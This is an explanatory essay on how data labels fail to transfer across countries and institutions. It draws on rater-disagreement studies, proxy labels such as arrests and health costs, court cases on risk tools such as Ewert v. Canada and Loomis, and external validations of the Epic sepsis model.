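Recruiting raters from more countries can't make a single majority label match the majority view in every country when those views differ. Suppose 20% of raters in country A and 70% in country B would call an item unsafe. A pool of 90 raters from A and 10 from B would give 18 + 7 = 25 "unsafe" votes out of 100, and a pool of 50 from each would give 10 + 35 = 45. The majority label is "safe" in both cases, although most raters in B disagree. "Unsafe" would win only if more than 60% of the pool came from B, and then most raters in A would disagree with the label.

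A developer who keeps the results by country can see that the figures are 20% and 70% and decide what to do in each place, which is impossible with only the majority label, however diverse the annotator pool was.

Many datasets have only three raters per item, so an item's label depends partly on which three people rate it. Three people drawn at random from the first pool would label the item "unsafe" 16% of the time, compared with 43% for three from the balanced pool. Even three raters from the balanced pool would catch the problem only when enough of them happen to come from B.

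*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tests a model trained on the majority labels in HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three raters. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. The model matched the majority label on 69% of test posts overall, but on 80% of those where all three raters had agreed and only 58% of those where they had not.

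Part of the gap is unavoidable, because when raters split two to one on a post, a third of them reject the "correct" label, and a different panel might have reversed it. More worryingly, when the model was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, it still gave its answer an average probability of 71%. Training on the share of votes for each label instead of the majority label made it less confident in these errors but no more accurate on disputed posts. A version that learned each frequent rater's habits separately was even less confident, and slightly less accurate.

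### Error, group or individual?

How a developer should handle disagreement between raters depends on its cause. The traditional view in machine learning is that raters disagree because they make mistakes, which averaging removes. Others think disagreement follows social groups such as nationalities, so averaging across groups removes real differences. Disagreement may also be mostly individual, in which case nationality would explain little of it.

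Carelessness can't explain all the disagreement in HateXplain, where raters also highlighted the words that led them to their label. When two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they often highlighted much the same words, and the overlap was about as large as between raters who agreed. They seem to have noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. Muhumuza and colleagues had no information about who the raters were, so they couldn't tell whether the threshold depended on culture or on the person.

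Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to sort these explanations. They treat labelling as a measurement and split disagreement into four parts:

- The item may be ambiguous. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and even one person might read it differently on two days.
- A rater may have a stable tendency across items, such as regularly missing sarcasm.
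- A rater may make a momentary mistake because of tiredness or distraction.
- Two raters may understand an item equally well but hold different views of what counts as offensive.

If the first three explain the disagreement, it still makes sense to look for one correct label. If the fourth is large, the correct label differs from person to person. To find out which is the case, Chew and colleagues propose that raters review one another's labels and reasons. Items that everyone struggles with are probably ambiguous. If particular pairs of raters regularly accept each other's reasoning and other pairs don't, the raters are probably applying different standards.

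Chew and colleagues tested this on a task that sounds fairly objective: deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and reviewed the labels two months later. Some raters were consistently stricter reviewers than others, and some pairs of raters agreed more than their strictness would predict. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual standards describe the task better than a single truth, though they point out that two people may agree regularly because they use the same shortcut. The evidence is modest, because there were only four raters and differences between items were nearly as large as differences in strictness. Still, if people apply different standards even to this task, a single standard for offensiveness seems less likely.

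The model that Saakyan and colleagues fitted can't distinguish a momentary mistake from a firmly held personal view of one item, because both end up in the residual εᵢⱼ. Researchers would have to ask the same people about the same items again to separate them.

The clearest evidence for individual differences comes from a study of reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to label posts containing a slur against their own community. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. Within each country in CREHate, alpha was between 0.34 and 0.46.

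These raters shared an identity but did not all choose the same label. The sample was small and came from networks of AI researchers, so it can't represent the communities. The raters also saw only the text, and their answers changed when they imagined a different author, so some of the disagreement comes from missing context. Some raters noted that in a few posts, what looked like a slur against gay men was the British word for cigarettes.

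These studies suggest that labels differ between countries, but differ more between individuals. The national differences may still matter at least as much for a dataset, because adding raters from one country tends to average out the individual differences within it, but not its difference from other countries. A thousand raters from country A would measure the 20% there very precisely, but would provide no information about the 70% in country B.

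### Testing a classifier on a new country

If labels depend on local judgement, a model trained in some countries should do worse in another. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GENDIS* with 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three raters from the channel's country decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if it did, whether its stance on gender was negative, positive or neutral.

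The table shows macro-F1 scores for SetFit, a method for training a classifier on a small number of labelled examples. An F1 score combines sensitivity and PPV for one label and is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all the labels.

| Countries in the training data | Detecting a reference to gender | Judging its stance |
|---|---|---|
| The test country only | 0.84 | 0.70 |
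| All three | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The other two only | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Training on two other countries instead of the test country lowered the score by 0.09 on the first task and 0.23 on the second. A shortage of data can't be the reason, because two countries supply more training comments than one. GPT-5.4, a large OpenAI model given only instructions and no training examples, scored 0.84 and 0.64. A small classifier therefore did about as well as this much larger model with local examples, and far worse without them.

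Koch, Tonneau and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between the countries. Some of these differences are in the comments themselves. Hindi appears in 46% of the Indian comments and Swahili in 51% of the Kenyan ones, so if either country's comments are left out of training, the classifier has few examples in that country's languages. That would be covariate shift, and more training comments in those languages could fix it.

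The raters may also have applied different standards. In Nigeria, they reached no majority on the stance of 306 comments they had agreed were about gender, compared with 14 in India and 42 in Kenya. Many of these comments used phrases such as "man must hustle", which one person might read as a description and another as a rule for how men should behave. But the difference between countries could reflect the comments or the particular three people who rated them in each country.

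The results can't show which of these explanations is correct, because no comment was labelled in more than one country. A stronger test would have raters in each of the three countries label the English-language comments from all three, as Lee and colleagues did with CREHate. Whatever the cause, the drop in GENDIS shows that a classifier may need local examples.

### Can language models replace the missing raters?

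Recruiting raters in many countries is expensive, so some developers ask a language model to predict what people there would say. Lee and colleagues made an early attempt with GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, by asking it whether posts were hateful. Its answers matched the American majority on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean majority on 74.7%. Asking whether a post was hateful "in Singapore" did not improve the match with Singapore's labels. Newer models may do better, and Lee and colleagues did not give GPT-4 any background information about the country.

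In a more recent test, Saakyan and colleagues trained two small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, to predict whether each quadrant of the cultural map would call an item unsafe. They also gave two small commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, a description of each quadrant's values and asked them to answer as raters from that quadrant would.

On DICES and CREHate, all four models beat a simple rule of always answering "unsafe". On D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from every quadrant, they did not beat it consistently. For two of the quadrants (secular with survival values, and traditional with self-expression values), every model did about as well as the rule or worse. This is a good reason not to use these four models as substitute raters, but it may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which Saakyan and colleagues did not test.

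They also tried models on an easier task, picking out the items that most need human raters from several cultures. They trained the two small models to distinguish 485 culturally sensitive comments in D3CODE from 485 that every quadrant considered safe. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Calling every comment sensitive would score 0.67, so both gains were small, and only Gemma's was statistically significant.

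Models trained on D3CODE also failed to pick out the sensitive items in CREHate and DICES. A developer with a new dataset would therefore first need raters from several cultures to label part of it, and could then use a model to choose which of the remaining items those raters should label.

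## What do labels taken from courts, billing and surveys record?

Developers can use arrest records as labels for predicting crime and hospital bills as labels for predicting illness, though police officers and billing clerks didn't create them for that purpose. Such records are cheap to obtain. Most arrests happen only if someone notices an offence, someone tells the police and the police act on it, and each of those steps can differ between places. The records still look more objective than a rater's opinion of a comment, because an arrest, for example, either happened or didn't.

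### Measuring what nobody can observe

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat such labels as measurements and use ideas from the social sciences to judge them. A construct is a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as poverty, medical need or a person's risk of reoffending. A proxy label stands in for it, and construct validity is how closely differences in the proxy correspond to differences in the construct. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) gives the example of whether differences in IQ scores correspond to differences in intelligence. A proxy can be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives the same result, without being valid. For example, two people who search a police database that leaves out all fraud will get the same answer, but the database is a poor measure of crime.

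Jacobs and Wallach regard validity as a matter of degree that depends on context. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises several of their checks, which are easy to apply to arrests as a proxy for crime:

- Content validity: does the proxy capture every relevant part of the construct? Arrests leave out crimes that nobody reports.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other measures of the same thing? Researchers could compare arrests with surveys that ask people whether anyone has robbed or attacked them.
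- Predictive validity: does it predict related things that we can observe, such as later convictions?
- Hypothesis validity: does it fit what researchers already know, for instance that most people commit fewer crimes as they get older?

A proxy can pass some of these checks for the wrong reason. Arrests in a neighbourhood this year may predict arrests there next year mainly because the police patrol the same streets.

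Comparing two groups or places requires a further property, measurement invariance, which means that the same score stands for the same thing in both. If T is the true value of the construct, S is the score and G is the group, then

P(S | T, G) = P(S | T)

Comparing groups by a proxy requires that two people with the same true value have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to. A proxy can be fairly valid within each of two countries and still not meet this requirement across them.

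### The same behaviour with different records

Suppose that in both county A and county B, 20% of people released from prison reoffend within two years, each committing one offence. County A's authorities record half of these offences, and county B's authorities record a quarter. A developer trains a model on county A's records, and county B adopts it.

| Per 1,000 people released | County A | County B |
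|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 200 | 200 |
| Have a recorded new offence | 100 | 50 |
| Average risk predicted by the model | 10% | 10% |
| Recorded rate | 10% | 5% |
| True rate | 20% | 20% |

The model predicts twice the reoffending rate that county B will record, although people behave identically in the two counties. Measurement invariance fails because 50% of people who reoffend are recorded as doing so in county A, but only 25% are in county B. An analyst in county B would probably conclude that the model overestimates risk and halve its predictions. The halved predictions would match the local records but would be a quarter of the true rate, whereas the original predictions were half of it.

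The AUROC differs too little between the counties to give much warning. Suppose the model gives a random reoffender a higher risk than a random non-reoffender 75% of the time, and that the authorities miss offences at random. Some people without a record are then uncaught reoffenders, and the model ranks them below reoffenders with a record only half the time. The AUROC calculated from the records is (80 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.5) / 90 = 0.72 in county A and (80 × 0.75 + 15 × 0.5) / 95 = 0.71 in county B, a difference that few people would investigate.

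Uneven recording within a single county can do more damage. Suppose people in two neighbourhoods offend at the same rate, but the police record half of the offences in one and a quarter in the other. A model that uses home addresses will predict that residents of the first are twice as risky. Testing it on new records from the same police would make this prediction look correct, however many records there were.

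### Health spending as a label for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped American hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest medical need, but the developer had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future health costs, which insurers record in detail.

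The algorithm predicted cost with about equal accuracy for Black and White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

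The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Together they tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. New York State regulators called on UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show it was free of racial bias.

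Changing the label worked because the records already contained a better one. The count of chronic illnesses is still a proxy for need, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Bills would be an even worse measure of need across countries, because they also depend on local prices and on who pays.

### Wealth scores that are relative to one country

Survey data can fail in a similar way even when everyone answers honestly. Many poor countries have few reliable figures on household income, so the Demographic and Health Surveys, a long-running international programme, ask what people own and what their homes are like. Statisticians combine the answers into a wealth index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households. They normally do this separately for each country, so a score of zero means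 average for that country.

An index that compares households with their national average can give the same possessions different scores in different countries. As a simplified example, suppose a survey asks about ten possessions, and the index is the number of standard deviations by which a household is above or below its national average. Households own an average of six of the ten in country A and three in country B, with a standard deviation of two in both. A household that owns five scores (5 − 6) / 2 = −0.5 in country A and (5 − 3) / 2 = +1 in country B.

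These scores are useful for finding the poorest villages within either country, but they cause problems when a developer pools them to train a model that estimates wealth from satellite images. Two villages with the same roofs and roads may have labels of −0.5 and +1, so the model is trained to predict different scores from images that don't show that difference. A charity that used the scores to divide its budget between the countries would also favour the wrong households.

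One solution, used in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being in Africa* (Yeh, Perez and colleagues, 2020), is to build a single index from all the countries' surveys. The paper's model explained about 70% of the variation in village wealth in countries it wasn't trained on. That is a good result for a label moving between countries, but a shared scale doesn't guarantee measurement invariance. The index gives a motorbike the same weight everywhere, although the interviews in India showed that owning one can mean very different things in a city and a village.

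Another solution is to keep the national scores and limit how people use them. *Microestimates of wealth for all low- and middle-income countries* (Chi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) trains a model on surveys from 56 countries and maps wealth in 135. Its main map shows relative wealth, so it can be used to compare places within a country, but comparing countries requires further information, such as national income.

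### Ewert v. Canada

Prison services use risk scores to decide where prisoners live and whether to support their release. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a prison service may rely on such scores without checking that they are valid for Indigenous people.

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder and had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. He challenged five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used:

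- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which assesses psychopathy but which staff also used to assess the risk of reoffending
- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which both assess the risk of further violence
- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of further sexual and violent offences
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO), which assesses the risk of further sexual offences and which staff use in planning treatment.

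Ewert argued that researchers had developed and tested these tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible.

At the trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools were probably subject to "cross-cultural variance", meaning that their reliability or validity varies with a person's cultural background. Such variance is a failure of measurement invariance. Hart couldn't say how large the effect was and thought it might be tolerable or profound. The government's expert, Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight where it conflicted with Hart's.

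The prison service's handling of the complaint counted against it. Ewert first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged open questions and said it would get an outside opinion, but it never did. In 2005 it told him it was reviewing its tools. Two courts dismissed an earlier case, in 2007 and 2008, partly because this review was under way. By the trial in 2015, there was no evidence that the service had finished it. The service had meanwhile studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it knew such research was possible.

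The trial judge ruled for Ewert. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2016 because nobody had shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous people. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Wagner wrote for the majority that Ewert had to show that the service had not taken reasonable steps to check the tools, not that they were inaccurate. The service had done nothing for almost two decades despite credible concerns.

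The government also argued that the law required only careful record-keeping, and that actuarial scores (calculated from statistics on past offenders) can predict well or badly but can't be "accurate". Wagner answered that the service valued the tools because they could be scientifically validated, which was a further reason to expect the service to validate them. The two dissenting judges shared the majority's concern about the service's inaction, but they read the law as requiring accurate records of facts and test scores, not research into the tests themselves.

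All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. His equality claim failed because the evidence showed a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk. Wagner pointed out that an inaccurate tool could also underestimate risk and so endanger the public. The court therefore made no finding that the tools were biased. It declared that the service had broken the law and would have to research cross-cultural variance to keep using the tools. Past decisions based on the scores remained in force.

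### What happened after the ruling

The prison service has since published research on risk assessment, but mostly about other tools. One recommendation for 2019–20, reproduced on the Canadian website Indigenous Watchdog, was that the service respond publicly to the ruling and have outside experts test every risk tool it used with Indigenous prisoners. The service replied by describing guidance for its staff on taking a prisoner's Indigenous social history into account.

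The Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) tests a scale that helps determine a new prisoner's security level, using about 8,000 admissions. The scale was not one of the five tools in Ewert's case. For men starting a new sentence, the AUROC was 0.70 for predicting involvement in a prison incident and 0.68 for a disciplinary charge. For men returning to prison after losing their conditional release, the values were only 0.58 and 0.56. The service's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Women Offenders* (2023) reports that the scale retains predictive validity for women at intake.

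The labels in this research are the prisons' own records. Among men starting a new sentence, 93% of those the scale rated maximum security had a recorded incident, compared with 39% of those it rated minimum. Some of this gap could arise because staff watch maximum-security prisoners more closely and so record more of their incidents. An AUROC for Indigenous men also measures only how well the scores rank those men by risk, so it can't show whether the same score corresponds to the same risk for Indigenous and non-Indigenous prisoners, which was the issue in Ewert's case.

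That distinction matters in a newer dispute. Two Indigenous women, Martha Kahnapace and Aileen Michel, tried to bring a class action on behalf of all Indigenous women in federal custody since 1991. They alleged that the Custody Rating Scale places Indigenous women in higher security than it should (Federal Court, 2023). The court refused to certify the action. According to Law360's *Federal Court of Appeal decision keeps class action alive*, an appeal court upheld that refusal in March 2025 but allowed Michel to amend the claim to allege systemic discrimination and apply again. The scale's predictive validity doesn't settle the claim, because the scale could rank Indigenous women correctly and still put too many of them in maximum security.

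The Correctional Service of Canada's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the service was developing another guide to help staff consider Indigenous social history and was setting up an advisory circle of Indigenous Elders and researchers. The service's list of its research, *Federally sentenced Indigenous peoples*, includes no title that names any of Ewert's five tools, though a report with a general title might cover one.

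Other researchers have tested some of the five. Lee, Hanson and Blais, in *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, compared 653 Indigenous and 1,560 White men with a history of sexual crimes. The Static-99R, a revised version of the Static-99, predicted new sexual offences about equally well in both groups. The Static-2002R predicted them only for White men, even though eight of its 14 items come from the Static-99R. An earlier, smaller study they summarise found a similar pattern. With the Static-99 or its revision, the AUROC was 0.71 for Indigenous men and 0.74 for the others, compared with 0.61 and 0.76 with the Static-2002R. A successful test of one tool is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the two share most of their items.

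The same paper explains how a question can lose its meaning in another culture. Both tools factor in whether an offender's victim was "unrelated", but people in a more collectivist culture may have a wider idea of who counts as a relative. Two assessors could then score the same facts differently.

The broadest evidence comes from *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2024), which combined 91 studies of 22 tools, covering about 60,000 Indigenous people and 238,000 others in several countries. Most of the tools predicted reoffending moderately well, but many were significantly more accurate for one group than the other, especially those based on facts that can't change, such as criminal history. The PCL-R and the VRS-SO, two of the tools in Ewert's case, were among the most accurate and had some of the smallest differences between groups.

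So the later evidence is fairly favourable to three of the five tools, if we count the revised Static-99. It doesn't show the court was wrong, because the service did not have this evidence when it made its decisions about Ewert. Both papers disclose that some of the researchers helped create tools they evaluated.

Studies of reoffending usually measure it by new charges or convictions. Lee, Hanson and Blais cite evidence that Canadian police are more likely to arrest Indigenous people. If so, these records may capture a larger share of Indigenous people's offences than of other people's. A tool could then predict the records equally well for both groups while overstating how much more often Indigenous people reoffend.

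### A warning instead of a study

Two years before Ewert's victory, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the use of COMPAS in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). COMPAS is commercial software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, and nobody had tested it on Wisconsin's population. The state said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned this when refusing him probation.

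Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and couldn't check the score, because the company kept its method secret. His expert witness added that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

The evidence from other states was mixed. A New York study had found the accuracy of the COMPAS reoffending scale satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found that the general scale reached the usual standard, an accuracy value of 0.70, but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed a study of its own.

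The court nevertheless allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report that includes a score must also contain written warnings, among them that COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample and that "no cross-validation study for a Wisconsin population has yet been completed". The court added that officials should update the warnings if someone carried out such a study. It upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the judge said it would have been the same without the score.

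The warning that nobody has tested the score in Wisconsin is accurate, but it doesn't tell a judge whether the score is too high, too low or about right, or by how much it is off. The Canadian ruling required research that could answer those questions. However, that ruling rested on a specific statute, whereas Loomis relied on a general right to due process.

COMPAS had also moved from prisons to courts, an example of the portability trap. Its developer designed it to help prison officials plan treatment and supervision, and the court noted that sentencing has other purposes, such as punishment and deterrence. Even if a local study showed that COMPAS predicts reoffending in Wisconsin, that wouldn't establish that a sentence should be based on the risk of reoffending.

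### Is an imperfect tool better than none?

If a prison or court stops using a flawed tool, someone still has to make the decision and may do worse. The Wisconsin judges worried about leaving important choices to intuition, and the Canadian government argued that actuarial scores reduce the bias in clinicians' personal judgements.

Lee, Hanson and Blais cite three research reviews to support the view that structured methods, particularly statistical ones, predict reoffending more accurately than unstructured judgement. One of the three, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate than human experts on average. They did substantially better in between a third and a half of the studies, and substantially worse in only a few.

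An average across many settings can't show that a particular tool will predict better than the staff of a particular prison. The tool may lose accuracy in a new population, and local staff may know things about that population that the tool leaves out. Finding out requires comparing them in the target setting. The Canadian prison data come close to such a comparison, because staff set the final security level after seeing the Custody Rating Scale result and making their own assessment. For Indigenous men on new sentences, the final levels had an AUROC of 0.68 for incidents, compared with 0.70 for the scale alone. Staff judgement therefore didn't improve the predictions, but these data don't test how well staff would predict without the scale.

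Such comparisons may also favour the tool, because researchers score both the tool and the experts against institutional records, and often build the tool to predict those records. An expert in county B who correctly estimated that 20% of people would reoffend would appear wrong by a factor of four.

Tools can also depend on human judgement, because people often supply their inputs. The Government of British Columbia found that its own risk assessment predicted reoffending well for both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. But some probation officers recorded a need, such as help with addiction, whenever it was present, while others recorded it only if they thought it had contributed to the crime. The same entry could therefore mean different things within one probation service.

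A tool's mistakes can also be more uniform than people's. Suppose everyone in a group has a true risk of 20%, and officials deny parole to anyone with an estimated risk above 25%. If a tool estimates 30% for everyone, the whole group is denied parole. If half the officials estimate 10% and half estimate 30%, each estimate is also off by 10 points, but only half the group is denied parole. This is unfair in a different way, because people with the same risk get different decisions.

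The defence is strongest as an argument for keeping a reasonably accurate tool while researchers test it, an option the majority in Ewert's case left open. It is a much weaker argument against testing, because nobody can know whether an imperfect tool is better than the alternative in a new setting without measuring both. Olver and colleagues recommend choosing tools that are at least moderately accurate, with as little difference between groups as possible. They would also supplement fixed facts about a person's past with things that can change, such as progress in treatment.

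## How do medical models fare in a new hospital or country?

Hospitals, like Canada's prison service, must decide whether to rely on a score developed elsewhere. One much-tested example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save the patient, so a warning is most useful if it comes before staff recognise the sepsis themselves.

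Epic Systems, the American company that made the sepsis model, supplies many hospitals with their electronic records software. It trains its models on data from a few hospitals and then offers them to its other customers. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the sepsis model after its release in 2018.

### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three external validations covering 11 sites and about 920,000 patients, and found an average AUROC of only 0.65.

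That average is a poor guide to any one hospital. In one of the three studies, the AUROC at nine hospitals ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the most sepsis (about 12% of patients, compared with 4% and 5% at the two with the highest AUROCs). Although a higher sepsis rate doesn't lower the AUROC by itself, hospitals with a lot of sepsis probably treat sicker patients in general, and sepsis is harder to pick out when most patients have abnormal readings.

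The timing of the alerts was also a problem. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, which used the threshold Epic recommended. For sepsis within six hours of an alert, the sensitivity was 14.7% and the PPV was 7.6%. Over the whole hospital stay, these figures rose to 41.5% and 31.4%, but this measure also counted late alerts as correct. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis began.

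### Why did version 1 do worse than Epic reported?

One possible problem is that the model uses antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so if the order raises the patient's score, the score may predict sepsis fairly well but only reflect what doctors already suspect. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this by counting only the scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Version 1's accuracy fell below a moderate level.

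Using antibiotics as an input also makes the model depend on local prescribing habits. If doctors at one hospital prescribe antibiotics at the first sign of fever, while doctors at another wait for test results, an antibiotic order at the second hospital is stronger evidence of sepsis. The same input then indicates a different risk at each hospital. This is called concept shift, and it can happen even if the two hospitals' patients are identical.

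Differences in how sepsis was labeled may also explain some of the gap between Epic's figures and everyone else's. Wong and colleagues mention the use of non-clinical outcome labels, and according to Ostermayer and colleagues, Epic originally identified sepsis from the level of lactic acid in the blood. The Houston study instead used Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. A patient can have sepsis by one definition and not by the other, so researchers may have tested the model on a different outcome from the one it was predicting, a problem known as label-definition mismatch.

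Ostermayer and colleagues also think racial differences probably contributed, because 59% of their patients were Hispanic and 26% were Black, unlike the patients whose data Epic is likely to have used. But they don't report the alert's accuracy by race. Race is unlikely to be the main explanation, because version 1 also had an AUROC of only 0.62 and 0.63 in two studies at the University of Michigan, where 73% of the patients in a later sample were White.

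None of these studies changed one feature of the model at a time, so they can't show how much each cause mattered.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on records of their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

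Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. For each system, the researchers found the threshold that would flag 60% of the patients who later developed sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
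| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 clearly performed better than version 1, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14% on the same patients. It remained moderately accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before staff showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. Epic's own figures for version 2, between 0.83 and 0.86, were similar to the four systems' results.

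Version 1 did better here than in the earlier studies. A likely reason is that Wong and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency department, while the earlier studies covered admitted patients. The median visit at MetroHealth lasted about five hours, so many of the patients there were probably not very ill and were easy to rank below those with sepsis. AUROCs from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same model.

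The 60% sensitivity also leaves some patients out. Version 2 can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour unless blood count results are available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as missed, the model flagged about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

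### Why can a ranking carry over when a threshold does not?

The AUROC depends only on how a model's scores rank patients, so it can stay the same in a new hospital even when the old threshold no longer works. Suppose hospitals A and B have similar patients, but hospital B orders fewer blood tests, and the missing results halve every score. The ranking and the AUROC don't change, but hospital B would need a threshold of 20 to get the results that hospital A gets with 40.

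A score of 30 in version 2 may not mean the same risk at every hospital, because the score isn't a probability. Tuning also changes the model, so two hospitals may use different formulas to calculate the score. The patients differ too. At Michigan, most sepsis began after the patient had left the emergency department, often in people who were already seriously ill. Wong and colleagues think such sepsis is harder to predict, which would explain why Michigan needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases. With Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught a smaller share.

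The ranking didn't carry over perfectly either, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, and this had a large effect on false alarms. The model flagged 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis, compared with 4% of MetroHealth's. This gave Michigan the lower PPV, even though sepsis was more than twice as common there, which would normally make PPV higher. With MetroHealth's specificity, Michigan's PPV would have been about 39% instead of 13%.

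### Doctors' orders are part of the label

Under Sepsis-3, researchers count an infection as "suspected" only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would therefore go into the data as not having it. If a model flagged that patient, researchers would count the alert as a false alarm, even though it would have been the most valuable kind.

The alerts can also affect the labels. A doctor who sees an alert may order a culture and antibiotics to be safe, which makes the patient more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct partly because it led to the orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's measured accuracy, since the alerts were on during their study. But the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably when version 2 replaced version 1, so the new version probably did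 not change doctors' orders much, though version 1 may already have done so.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the standard version 2 of a sepsis prediction model, without local tuning, at three Boston-area hospitals. The model ran silently, so staff never saw its scores. Over 31,951 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.86, which suggests that the model can rank patients well at a new hospital before it is tuned there.

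### How many alerts are false?

At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, version 2 had a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5% at the Boston hospitals, or about six false alarms for every true one. But Tuttle and colleagues calculated these figures using only one score per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score from the whole stay. A nurse can't choose scores this way, because it requires knowing who will develop sepsis and when.

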